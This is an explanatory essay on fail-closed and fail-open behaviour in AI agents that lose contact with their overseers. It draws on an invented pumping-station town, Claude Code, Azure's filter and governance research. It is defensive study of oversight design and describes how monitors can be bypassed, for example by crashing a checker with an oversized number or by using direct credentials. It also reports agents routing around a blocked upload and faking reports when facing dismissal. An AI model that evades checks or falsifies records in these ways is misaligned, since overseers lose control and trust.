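# Fail-Safe and Fail-Open Behaviour in AI Systems That Lose Contact With Their Overseers

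## What overseers do for an AI system and how contact with them is lost

An AI agent is a system that plans a step towards a goal, takes it, looks at the result and repeats. Agents write and run code, move money and control machinery, and many of them are supervised remotely. Their oversight infrastructure can include a person at a console, a second model that vets actions, a service that issues passwords, a stop control and a log. These usually reach the agent over a network, which can fail. Engineers use "fail-safe" and "fail-open" to describe what a system does when that happens. Which behaviour suits an agent depends first on what its overseers were doing for it.

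Most supervision acts on the software around the model rather than the model itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It turns the model's outputs into actions and can include checkpoints where an action waits for approval. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) makes the same distinction from a legal perspective. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the account sends it. An overseer can therefore restrain an agent, whatever the model produces, by controlling what the program may do, as long as that control reaches the program.

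In an invented example, four AI agents each run a pumping station for a town. They set pump speeds, order treatment chemicals and send notices to residents, and a remote centre supervises all four. Each station's tank holds 3,000 cubic metres and demand on it is 500 cubic metres an hour, so a full tank lasts six hours with the pumps off. The four agents share a spending limit of $12,000 a month.

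The invented town has gone further than regulators advise. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, warn with their partners that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. A utility following this advice would have conventional controllers inside the station enforce the hard limits on pressure and dosing, and let the agent choose only within those limits. The controllers would keep working if the station lost its outside connections, because they don't need any.

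### What goes missing with each function

An overseer's most familiar job is to approve actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual setting in which it asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access. In its automatic setting, now the usual default, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. When no approver is available, work that needs approval stalls and the rest continues.

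It is hard to say how much safety is lost when an AI system loses contact with the person who approves its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people reject only 3% of individual permission requests, and that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. The rejected requests may be the ones that matter for safety. Still, these figures are a reason not to assume that a connected agent is closely supervised.

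Monitoring is different because the agent does not wait for it. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, describes software that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds and halts the agent or calls a person when something looks wrong. If monitoring stops, the agent's work looks the same, but a mistake runs for longer. Even a connected monitor may be too slow. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries to a generic coding agent inside an AI company. One unsafe situation they identified is that the command to kill the agent comes after the harmful output. They trace this to slow decision procedures, or to a warning signal that was generated but then held in a queue or lost on the way.

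Watching also depends on two separate flows of information, and a designer can plan for the loss of each. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes that when sensor readings stop arriving, the system should substitute forecasts for quantities that change slowly, assume conservative values for safety-critical ones, and suspend optimisation where it has no safe substitute. When the agents lose contact with the tier that coordinates them, each should freeze its proposed actions at the last arrangement that worked for all of them together. Otherwise, actions that are each valid alone may be impossible in combination, as when four chemical orders each fit the town's remaining budget but together exceed it.

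When an agent loses contact with the service that issues its permissions, it can obtain no new credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts), and the centre cannot take back the old ones. A key that the centre issued in the morning still works at noon unless the supplier's system checks with the centre each time the key is used. An expired credential can also look like a different fault. In earlier versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's list of error messages, an expired login token made every request to the classifier fail, and the program then denied every action that needed a check until it had a fresh token. To the agent, this looked like a fault in the classifier, which was working normally.

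Overseers may not notice for weeks that they have lost the stop control, because the loss has no visible effect until somebody tries to stop the agent. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system and that the halt leave it in a safe state. Perez points out that this requirement leaves much unspecified. A stop at one site may leave the activity running at another, and tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent remain after it halts. Stopping can also create a hazard. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can set off the runaway reaction it was meant to prevent, and on public roads, outages have left robotaxis standing in traffic.

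One of Perez's scenarios resembles the pumping stations. An agent that controls energy diverts power from a country's desalination plants, and stopping the agent does not restore the water immediately because capacity takes days to return. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that passed screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked anyone with clear authority.

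Missing records are the last loss an overseer notices, often only after the link is back. A log kept at the centre lacks the hours when nobody was watching. One kept at the station covers those hours, but the agent may be able to alter it. Perez cites a simulated case in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it afterwards. A local log that the agent can add to but not edit is safer, though it takes separate hardware or at least separate permissions at every station.

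### Checks before an action and checks after it

Overseers perform some of these functions before the system acts and others afterwards. If they check an action beforehand, the system waits for their verdict before taking it. In a later check, they decide whether to accept the action, correct it or try to undo it.

Reviewing an action afterwards does little good if the action cannot be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that later review alone is not enough for emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code releases where an irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk. Partnership on AI likewise classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and actions through outside services as conditionally reversible. At the pumping stations, the agent can set a pump speed back within minutes, and it may be able to cancel a chemical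 order, depending on the supplier. It cannot recall a notice that tells residents to boil their water, and a correction will not reach everyone who read the notice.

When a reviewer is unavailable, Claude Code treats checks made before an action differently from checks made after the work is finished. If the server that reviews a shell command returns no verdict, the program denies the command. The program can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper whose actions go through the same review as they happen. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its final report. If the classifier is unavailable at that point, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This seems sensible, because withholding the report would not undo the work.

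Reviewing actions afterwards can catch a problem too late, even when every part of the system is working. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring their internal agents after a session ends, so a risk score may arrive when the code is already in the company's codebase. An hour-long outage makes little difference to such a review if the records survive, but it holds up every action that must be checked beforehand.

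### How contact fails

In a partition, two parts of a system keep running but cannot exchange messages. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures that partitions had caused in 25 widely used systems. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that partitions occurred as often as once a week in working networks and took from tens of minutes to hours to repair. A full tank would outlast many such repairs, but a tank at a quarter of its capacity holds enough water for only an hour and a half and might run out first.

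A complete partition leaves no route between the two sides. In a partial partition, two groups cannot reach each other but a third group can reach both, so a machine can appear up to some machines and down to others. Alquraan and colleagues attribute 29% of the failures they studied to partial partitions, which designers had mostly not anticipated. In the town, station 1 would lose contact with the centre while station 2 could still reach both, leaving a detour through station 2. *Fault-Tolerant Computing with Unreliable Channels (Extended Version)* (2023) adds flaky connections, which come and go, and notes that theorists have given them little attention.

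A link can also work in only one direction. This is the least common kind of partition and mainly affects protocols that send messages without waiting for an acknowledgement, but it can be serious. In one case that Alquraan and colleagues describe, a main server could receive nothing, yet its heartbeats (regular messages that show a machine is alive) still reached the backup. The backup detected no failure and never took over, so the system hung. The direction of the fault can also affect whether a system responds. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (2018) reports an experiment in which the coordination service ZooKeeper did not react to a loss of traffic in one direction. It did react to a loss in the opposite direction, but failed to remove all the faulty machines.

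An AI system can lose its checker even when the network is working. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a supervision layer for robots that halts everything if the checker crashes, rather than letting the robot act unmonitored, though the paper concedes that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical work. A checker, whether a server or a person, may also receive more requests than it can handle. Reid and colleagues include saturated human oversight among the failures to expect when many agents interact. A checker may also be running but slow to respond. Claude Code normally shows the user a waiting message after 20 seconds without data, but the request has not yet failed, and the general time limit on a request is ten minutes by default. People have to choose these limits because nothing in the network marks when a slow response should be treated as lost contact.

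At one of the pumping stations, the faults would look like this:

| What has happened | What the station's agent observes | What the centre observes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete partition | No reply | No reports from the station |
| Crashed checker | No reply, or a failed connection | Reports still arrive, but nothing answers requests |
| Overloaded checker | No reply, a late one, or an error message | A growing queue |
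| Slow checker | No reply yet | A request in progress |
| Link fails from centre to station | No reply | Normal reports, and commands that have no effect |
| Link fails from station to centre | No reply, though commands still arrive | No reports, though its commands still work |

An agent that has asked for approval and received no reply cannot tell whether the request was lost, the checker crashed after receiving it, or the checker approved it and the reply was lost. Many systems simply assume a cause. Alquraan and colleagues observe that modern systems treat an unreachable machine as crashed. If the machine is still running on the other side of a network partition, both sides may continue to act.

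Error messages can partly explain why contact was lost. When Claude Code's classifier is unavailable, the program tries to give the cause one of the labels Anthropic lists: rate-limited, overloaded, server error, timed out or connection failed. The first three generally mean that some server was working well enough to return an error. "Timed out" means only that no answer came in time, and the program gives no label if none fits.

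Repeating a request also carries a risk, because the same actions could be carried out twice. For this reason, Claude Code does not re-run a request if the response breaks off after the model has begun to issue instructions. For the town, repeating a request to set a pump to a given speed is harmless, but repeating a chemical order means paying for a second delivery.

Suppose that at two in the afternoon the agent at station 3 asks the centre to approve a chlorine order and gets no answer. Its tank is half full, which leaves three hours of water if the pumps stop. Should the agent immediately hold the pump speed, change it or shut down? What may it keep doing while it is out of contact, when it can see its own tank but not what the other three agents are spending from the shared $12,000? And what happens on reconnection, when the centre finds unapproved orders and notices?

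## The meanings of fail-safe, fail-closed, fail-open and fail-operational

Suppose an AI agent at a town's water treatment station needs approval to order chlorine, but nobody is available to give it. The approval check is fail-closed if the station's software drops the order, and fail-open if the software places the order anyway. Neither term describes whether the town's water will stay drinkable, because that depends on how much chlorine the station has in stock. "Fail-safe" does describe the outcome, so people who use it as a synonym for fail-closed are claiming that the water will stay safe without having checked the stock.

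The full set of terms, applied to the same station:

| Term | Meaning | At station 3, with the centre out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | On failure, the system moves to the condition expected to do least harm, which need not be a stop | The pumps go to whatever speed suits the tank level |
| Fail-secure | On failure, the protection against intruders stays in place | Nobody new can log in to the supplier account |
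| Fail-closed | When nobody can make the check, the system refuses the action | The software drops the chlorine order |
| Fail-open | When nobody can make the check, the action goes ahead unchecked | The software places the chlorine order |
| Fail-operational | After a failure the system keeps performing its function, perhaps in reduced form | The station keeps supplying water at a fixed pump speed |
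| Fail-silent | A failed component stops producing output instead of producing wrong output | A faulty checker sends nothing, rather than a wrong approval |
| Fail-deadly | On failure, the system does harm that its designers chose in advance, usually to deter an attacker | No use in a waterworks |

A train's air brakes are the textbook example of a fail-safe design. Pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. This works because a stationary train is usually in a safe state, a condition that a system can reach and hold without outside help and with acceptable risk. An aircraft in flight cannot quickly reach such a state, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational. Perez proposes a similar legal requirement for institutions. Hospitals, banks and utilities would owe the people they serve a duty to sustain essential services while an AI system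 is interrupted. He notes that existing rules on emergencies and recovery do not require these institutions to be able to deliver the service without AI.

"Fail-deadly" behaviour is a deliberate choice. A nuclear force is fail-deadly if the destruction of its commanders triggers retaliation. Britain's letters of last resort, the prime minister's sealed orders to submarine captains, may contain an instruction to retaliate.

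"Open" and "closed" also change meaning between trades. A valve that fails open lets water through, but an electrical switch that fails open breaks the circuit and stops the current. Software engineers use "open" as plumbers do, so a check that fails open lets requests through. In a pumping station, where all three trades work on the same equipment, a specification with only the words "fails open" could result in a stopped pump, a flowing pipe or an unapproved order.

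### The electric door lock

Locksmiths sell two kinds of electric lock. In one, an electromagnet holds the door shut, so the door opens when the power fails. This lock is called fail-safe because people can still get out of a burning building if the fire destroys the wiring. In the other, a spring holds the bolt in place until a current releases it, so the door stays locked when the power fails. This lock is called fail-secure because cutting the cable doesn't let a thief in.

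When an electric lock loses power, a door that unlocks lets people escape a fire but also lets a thief in, while one that stays locked keeps the thief out but may trap people inside. Which condition does "least harm" depends on which emergency the designer had in mind. The lock detects only the loss of current, so it cannot distinguish a fire from a burglary.

Builders often get around this with a mechanical handle on the inside, so the door stays locked from the street but anyone in the building can still leave. This works because the two dangers come from opposite sides of the door, so a designer can set separate rules for leaving and entering. A system that controls an AI agent can sometimes do the same by refusing most actions during an outage while still allowing a few protective ones.

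### The check and the thing it controls

In a door lock, the same part enforces the rule and moves, but in the pumping station these jobs are separate. An approval service decides whether a command may go to the pump, and the pump follows the last accepted command. An outage can therefore affect the check and the pump differently. For example, suppose the agent asks either to start a stopped pump or to shut down a running one, and the approval service does not respond.

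| | The pump ends up stopped | The pump ends up running |
|---|---|---|
| **The check fails closed** | The agent asked to start a stopped pump, and the software refused | The agent asked to shut down a running pump, and the software refused |
| **The check fails open** | The agent asked to shut down a running pump, and the command went through unchecked | The agent asked to start a stopped pump, and the command went through unchecked |

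A fail-closed check therefore leaves the machine doing whatever it was already doing. If the check refuses a shutdown command, the machine keeps running. Whether that is safe depends on the state of the water system. If the tank is a quarter full, stopping the pump leaves the town without water in an hour and a half, but if a main has burst downstream, keeping the pump running floods the street. Any of the table's four outcomes could be the fail-safe one, depending on conditions. The robotaxis that outages left stopped in traffic were not in a safe state.

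This is also why a specification can be both fail-closed and fail-operational. The station could reject every new order and every change of pump speed while its conventional controllers keep supplying water. The approval service would then be fail-closed, while the waterworks as a whole would be fail-operational.

### The origin of "fail-safe defaults"

The habit of equating refusal with safety comes largely from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among their design principles for shared computers. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted. For example, it should keep a list of who may open a file, rather than a list of who may not. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

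They argued that errors in a permission list come to light in ordinary use, while errors in an exclusion list can go unnoticed. If an administrator forgets to put a legitimate user on a permission list, the system refuses that user, who complains, and somebody corrects the list. If the administrator forgets to put an intruder on an exclusion list, the system lets the intruder in, and perhaps nobody ever notices.

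The argument works well for files on a shared computer, where a wrongly refused user loses some time. It applies less well to a pump, because its users go on drinking while the administrator corrects the list. It also depends on refused users complaining, and an AI agent may look for another route instead. Anthropic describes an internal case in which its model, Claude, failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic checker stopped the attempt. Refusing by default protects a system only if the refusal also covers the other routes.

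Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, applies the 1975 principle to agents almost literally. The component that carries out actions requires a signed permit for each specific action, and only the authorisation service can sign permits. If the service is down, no permits exist and nothing runs, so the design needs no special rule for outages. In Fatmi's tests, all 200 requests made during a timeout or with the kill switch on were denied or deferred, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. In normal operation, however, 0.07% of attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes this to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected on purpose, but a real agent will also produce malformed requests.

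### Claude Code's three behaviours

Products do not fit neatly under one term. Claude Code, the programming agent, denies a shell command when the server that reviews it gives no verdict, as the previous section described, which makes it fail-closed in that case. Its other behaviours come from the order in which it evaluates an action, which Anthropic sets out in its November 2026 documentation. It first applies any rules the user has written to allow, deny or ask about particular actions. It then approves most file reads, and edits to files in the working directory, without review, and sends only the remaining actions to the server.

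When the checker is down, those reads and edits continue as before. They didn't require a check in the first place, so this isn't fail-open behaviour. The designers had decided beforehand that a programmer could accept an unreviewed edit in the project folder. They made exceptions for writes to protected paths, which go to the checker, and for the first read outside the working directories, which goes to the user in an interactive session.

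A sub-agent's report is the case closest to fail-open. The review never withholds a report from the main agent. If an outage prevents the review, the report arrives with a note of caution, and if the review finds a problem, the report still arrives, but with a security warning. An outage therefore changes the wording of the note, which has an effect only if the main agent, also a language model, takes it seriously.

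So when its checker is missing, one product refuses some actions, allows others with a warning, and continues those that never needed the checker. The product as a whole is fail-operational, because a programmer can still read and edit code during the outage, though without most shell commands or network access.

Claude Code also distinguishes a missing reviewer from a missing answer. If a response arrives complete but contains no review results, or the server replies that it does not review this session, the program sends the action to a classifier it selects itself. If the response breaks off before the results arrive, the program denies the action. A company's network gateway can cause either outcome, depending on whether it removes the review from an otherwise complete response or cuts the response short. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, the program can end the agent's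 turn so that the agent doesn't keep repeating a request that fails.

This design can fail without producing an error. If a user tells Claude not to push code until they have looked at it, the checker will block a push on that basis. However, the program does not store the instruction as a rule, so the checker rereads the conversation each time. Condensing a long conversation to save space may remove the user's message, and the checker, working normally, then approves the push. Failing closed does not prevent this, because it applies only when the check itself fails. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

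### Azure's content filter

Microsoft made the opposite choice for its Azure OpenAI service, which gives other companies' programs access to language models. A content filter checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* said that if the filter was down or too slow, the request would still complete without filtering. The answer would come back with the ordinary success code and a field containing the message "The contents are not filtered".

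Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* still stated that policy in April 2026, in nearly the same words. The visible difference is that the error field now has a plural name instead of a singular one, so a program that looks only for the old name could miss the flag. In June 2026, Microsoft published an overview of guardrails for its Foundry platform, which extend the same kind of filtering to agents' tool calls. The overview does not state what happens when a guardrail cannot run.

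This is fail-open with a flag, and the flag leaves the decision to the developer. Microsoft advises developers to check that no error object has come back with the answer. An application that discards flagged answers makes the whole system fail-closed, so it gives no answer whenever the filter fails. But if the application checks only the success code, it passes unfiltered text to its users without anyone knowing. If the town's agents drafted their notices to residents through such a service, the programmer who wrote the station's software would have made this choice, possibly without realizing it.

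Microsoft made the opposite choice for actions. Its Agent Control Specification, published in 2026, is an open standard for checking agents at eight points, including before a tool call runs and before the final answer leaves the agent. It requires checks to fail closed when the policy, the evidence or the verdict cannot be processed. A plausible reason for the difference is that a person usually reads a chat answer before anything happens, whereas a tool call takes effect directly. This distinction is weaker when a program feeds the model's text straight into another system.

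### What designs for governing agents choose

Most of the 2026 proposals for supervising agents refuse actions by default, and their reasons differ in strength.

The simplest reason to fail closed is that wrongly blocking an action can do less harm than wrongly allowing it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that keeps programmers from sending confidential material to a coding agent. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns something unreadable or cannot be reached. For that task the reason is hard to dispute, because annoying a programmer is less harmful than exposing confidential data, which cannot be undone. The comparison comes out differently for a pump with a low tank, where the wrongly blocked action may be the one that keeps the water running.

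In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call fail-closed "the only acceptable default" for deployments in which governance guarantees are a regulatory requirement, and they want timeouts to block the action. Their claim covers only those deployments. If a regulator requires that no action run without a policy check, then refusal during an outage follows from the requirement. European law is less specific. As Perez points out, the EU's AI Act treats redundancy as an optional route to robustness, and a fail-safe plan as an optional part of redundancy. Regulatory requirements could also conflict during an outage if a utility had to guarantee its regulator both a check on every order and an uninterrupted water supply.

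The strongest reason is that the supervised party may be able to cause the failure. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested his own governance system, Oathpost, which can intercept an agent's actions in four places, including a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Five of the 1,360 generated test cases contained an integer of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more. The hook could not convert these numbers to the format it needed, so it never sent the decision service a request. In a session set to fail closed, the agent's call was refused, but the decision was not recorded. In a session set to fail open, nothing stopped the call, and only a counter of missing evidence went up.

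The policy in that test and the service that applied it were both correct, but an agent could get past them just by writing one very large number, either by accident or by following instructions on a web page it had read. Under fail-open rules, every bug that crashes the checker is also a way around it. The railway brake does not carry this risk, because a train does not act to damage its own brake pipe.

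Oathpost's factory setting is nevertheless fail-open with an alert. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, explains that each role an agent can hold has its own setting, and that the product's documentation recommends "closed" for any role whose rules are meant to be enforced. Shaw adds that a role left on the default enforces its policy only while the decision service answers. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about hidden mistakes applies here, because an operator who forgets to change a fail-closed default finds out when work stops during the first outage, while one who forgets to change a fail-open default may learn of it from the log.

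When an agent's call goes ahead without a decision, the software is designed to first write a marker to the local disk, for later delivery to the log, that the call ran ungoverned. *No Decision Without a Record* also applies the idea of failing closed to evidence as well as permission. The decision service writes each decision into the tamper-evident log before it answers, and if it cannot write, it gives no answer. Shaw broke the system in 13 ways, including crashes, full disks and network partitions, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Every decision that a client received was in the log. In separate tests through the product's client library, covering 17,810 calls and three kinds of crash, no call by a fail-closed role ran without a recorded approval. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop, on software Shaw wrote, so they show that the design can work but give little evidence of how often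 it would fail in a busy company.

Overload has the same effect as an outage in this system. A worker process of the decision service accepts up to 64 requests at a time and rejects any more with an error that the client cannot distinguish from an outage. Unless a retry succeeds, the role's setting applies. Under the default setting, a burst of activity by many agents could let some of their calls through unchecked, just when supervision is most useful.

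### What refusal costs

When a single component checks every tool call, its failure can block every agent. *Governed MCP* (2026), for example, places a language model inside the operating system to classify all agents' tool calls. If that model fails to load, runs out of memory or locks up, the system denies every call until the model recovers.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) goes further and denies every action once an agent has been out of contact with its certifying authority for longer than a set period. The paper names medical monitoring and energy grids as places where this design would put safety ahead of availability. It recommends duplicate routes to the authority, partly because an attacker who can jam the link can halt every agent in the area. It calls the halted condition a "Safe Halt State". That name is fair for an agent that drafts emails, but people's safety depends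 partly on a grid controller staying available. The design ensures that the check blocks actions when contact is lost, which doesn't establish that the grid is safe once its controller halts.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the robot paper mentioned in the previous section, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their fail-closed default can cause failures in time-critical work. They suggest redundancy and watchdogs (independent timers that detect when the supervision layer has frozen) as future work. They would not use outside supervision at all for control loops faster than a millisecond or for reflexes such as avoiding a collision. In those cases, they would put the safety rule in the robot's own controller or in a hardware interlock, where it does not depend on a remote checker.

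*AuthGuard-R* (2026) supervises robots controlled by a language model. It rejects ordinary actions when a signature is invalid, the robot's information is out of date or the policy checker throws an error, but a short list of emergency actions can be approved in advance: stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy covers these actions and sets narrow conditions on the robot's state. The paper also warns that a controller should not carry out the model's raw command merely because the authorisation program has crashed.

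This seems to be the most useful of the designs because its failure rule depends on the action. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that does the same for software tools. When the component that signs records is unreachable, calls in a closed class wait, while calls in an open class run and leave a signed record of the gap afterwards. At a pumping station, chemical orders could be in the closed class and a return to a moderate pump speed in the open one. Somebody still has to draw up the list, and the robot's list depends on stopping or going to the marked position being safe wherever the robot is.

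All these rules share a limit that the term "fail-silent" helps describe. A system can refuse an action when its checker gives no answer, but not when the checker approves the action by mistake. *Governed MCP* acknowledges this limit for what it calls "garbage-but-confident" output, a well-formed answer that is wrong, and relies on a calibration test at start-up and a further layer of rules to catch it. In Qin and colleagues' simulated trials, the monitor ran throughout but still missed 38.7% of the violations that occurred during execution. A fail-closed setting would not have caught those violations because the monitor never went silent.

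Oathpost tries to make its checker fail-silent by running each decision through two separately written policy engines. If they disagree, the service gives no decision and the role's failure setting applies. To test this, Shaw introduced 350 small faults into the engines and the code they share. Of the altered versions that loaded, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one test case and 25% passed every case unnoticed, though some of those changes may have made no difference to behaviour. The design is weakest against faults in the shared code, which can lead both engines to the same wrong answer. It also turns some wrong approvals into outages, which is an improvement for a role that fails closed, but a role on the factory setting lets the call through when the engines disagree.

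### Asking a person when the checker is missing

A human is the obvious substitute for an automatic checker that goes down, and Claude Code falls back on its user in some circumstances. If its checker blocks an action three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If Anthropic has switched the automatic mode off, new sessions start with human approval. But when the server fails to give a verdict, the program denies the action without asking the user.

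An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 supports that caution. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

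The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the checker had allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Adding a person to a working checker would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

For an outage, though, it makes sense to compare human approval with the other things a system can do without its checker. Refusing everything would have blocked all 1,053 commands, and letting everything through would have blocked none. Human approval blocked 143, so it was much closer to fail-open than to fail-closed, yet it looks like supervision in the log. Testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If a checker failed during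 a long job and every command went to the user instead, the user's blocking rate would move towards the lower figure.

The numbers have several limitations. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked harmless ones too would score just as well. Anthropic's review of real sessions also favoured the automatic checker, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

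None of this shows that people are poor judges in general. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections surely concern taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a reviewer who has little time and a large amount of context to read may simply approve requests without judging them, and that the important decision is when to ask and what to show. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

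Fatmi's design allows a middle course, in which the system defers an action until a person decides. During the outage, a deferred order has the same effect as a refused one, and the tank drains at the same rate. After the outage, a person can approve the order without the agent having to generate it again.

A human fallback is also harder to arrange at station 3. A programmer at a keyboard is on the agent's side of any break in the network, but the town's operators are at the centre, and whatever cut off the approval service has probably cut them off too. To ask a person, the station would need a telephone line that does not share the failed route, or a technician on the site. The technician would at least be deciding about one chlorine order with the store in view, without having already answered fifty prompts that afternoon.

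## Why a disconnected system must give up either oversight or action

When a system can't reach its overseer, refusing every request can leave a town short of water, and allowing every request can let through an order that nobody would have approved. The CAP theorem, a result about distributed databases, shows why better software can't avoid both problems while the connection is down.

Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the CAP theorem as a conjecture in a 2000 talk about web services that keep their data on many machines. He thought such a service could not guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance (CAP) together. Gilbert and Lynch published a proof in 2002, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, for which they had to define each term exactly.

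Consistency means that the machines together behave like one machine handling one request at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished must return the value just written, or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response, however long that takes. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

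### The proof

Suppose a service stores a single value on two machines, G1 and G2, and has all three properties.

1. The value starts as v0, and the network loses every message between G1 and G2.
2. Somebody writes a new value, v1, at G1. Availability requires the write to finish, although G1 cannot reach G2.
3. Somebody else then reads the value at G2. Availability requires G2 to answer.
4. G2 has received nothing from G1, so its situation is identical to one in which nobody wrote anything. In that situation v0 is the only correct answer, so G2 answers v0 here too.
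5. The write finished before the read began, so consistency requires the answer v1. The service cannot have all three properties after all.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. G2 cannot distinguish between two histories that require different answers, and no improvement to its software would change that.

Timers don't remove the problem either. Gilbert and Lynch prove the same result for machines that have timers and a network that delivers each message within a known time or not at all. Timers still help somewhat. A machine without one cannot tell a lost message from a slow one, so a service that always answers will sometimes answer wrongly even when every message eventually arrives. A timer lets the machine wait for the longest possible round trip and risk an out-of-date answer only if no reply has arrived by then.

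Any two of the properties are easy to achieve. A service that ignores all requests never gives an inconsistent answer, and one that always returns its initial value, v0, is always available. An AI agent that does nothing once it loses contact is like the first service, and one that never checks for new instructions is like the second.

### Permission that the agent cannot confirm

The same argument applies if the stored value is a permission. Suppose the centre has allowed station 3 to order chlorine from a certain supplier, and the line fails at two o'clock. At half past two the centre learns that the supplier's latest batch is contaminated and withdraws the permission. At three the agent is about to place an order.

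While disconnected, the agent cannot tell whether the centre has withdrawn its permission to place orders, because everything it can observe is the same either way. If it places an order, it may be acting against a withdrawal. If it waits, it will also wait when the centre has no objection. It therefore has to give up either oversight or action.

The centre knows just as little about the station. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) considers an overseer who has cancelled an agent's work and wants to confirm that it will have no further effects. Two remote jobs can look identical from outside even though only one has an effect still pending. If the remote system offers no reliable way to check for or block late effects, the paper's protocol returns "indeterminate".

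Even after an order to revoke an agent's authority is acknowledged, it may not have taken effect everywhere. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes eight gateways, the programs through which agents reach their tools, each holding a stored copy of an agent's authority. Two receivers acknowledge and save the revocation order, but one cannot pass it on, so the four gateways behind it can still change files and database records under the old authority. An overseer who relied on the acknowledgements would wrongly think the agent had lost all its access.

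Waiting preserves oversight only if the agent has no other way to act. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, recommends that agents only submit proposals and that a central service carry out every action. An agent that loses contact therefore pauses. In Salas's test of this design, the service issued 18 commands and 18 effects followed. When the test also included direct credentials for the outside system, eight more effects occurred that the central ledger did not record. Comparing the ledger with the outside system's journal revealed all eight, but only after they had happened. Station 3 would have the same gap if its agent held the supplier's password.

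### How far the analogy holds

An overseer makes decisions as well as storing values. A withdrawn permission fits the theorem closely, because the centre writes a value that the agent needs to read. A new approval fits less well, because the answer doesn't exist until somebody has considered the request. The agent is no better off in that case, since no system of copies could have put the answer at the station in advance. Consistency also ensures only that the agent acts on the latest decision, which may be a bad one.

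Some rules require no judgement or outside information. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks any transfer above 10 credits, which software can apply by reading the request. A limit on total spending, however, requires knowing what others have already spent. The trade-off does not affect actions that need no coordination, and *Complete CALM* (2026) develops a general criterion for identifying them.

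The theorem also applies to permission given in advance. Suppose the centre tells the agent in the morning that it may order chlorine until six o'clock, whatever happens. The agent can then order at three without checking, but the centre can no longer change its mind before six. When it learns of the contaminated batch, it can do nothing about the order. This arrangement may well be worthwhile, but it reduces oversight because the overseer must now wait instead of the agent.

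Reusing an old approval has the same weakness. Fatmi allows the authorisation service to store past decisions, as long as this does not lead it to apply an outdated policy. A disconnected agent with its own copy of a decision could not meet that condition, because it cannot check whether the policy has changed.

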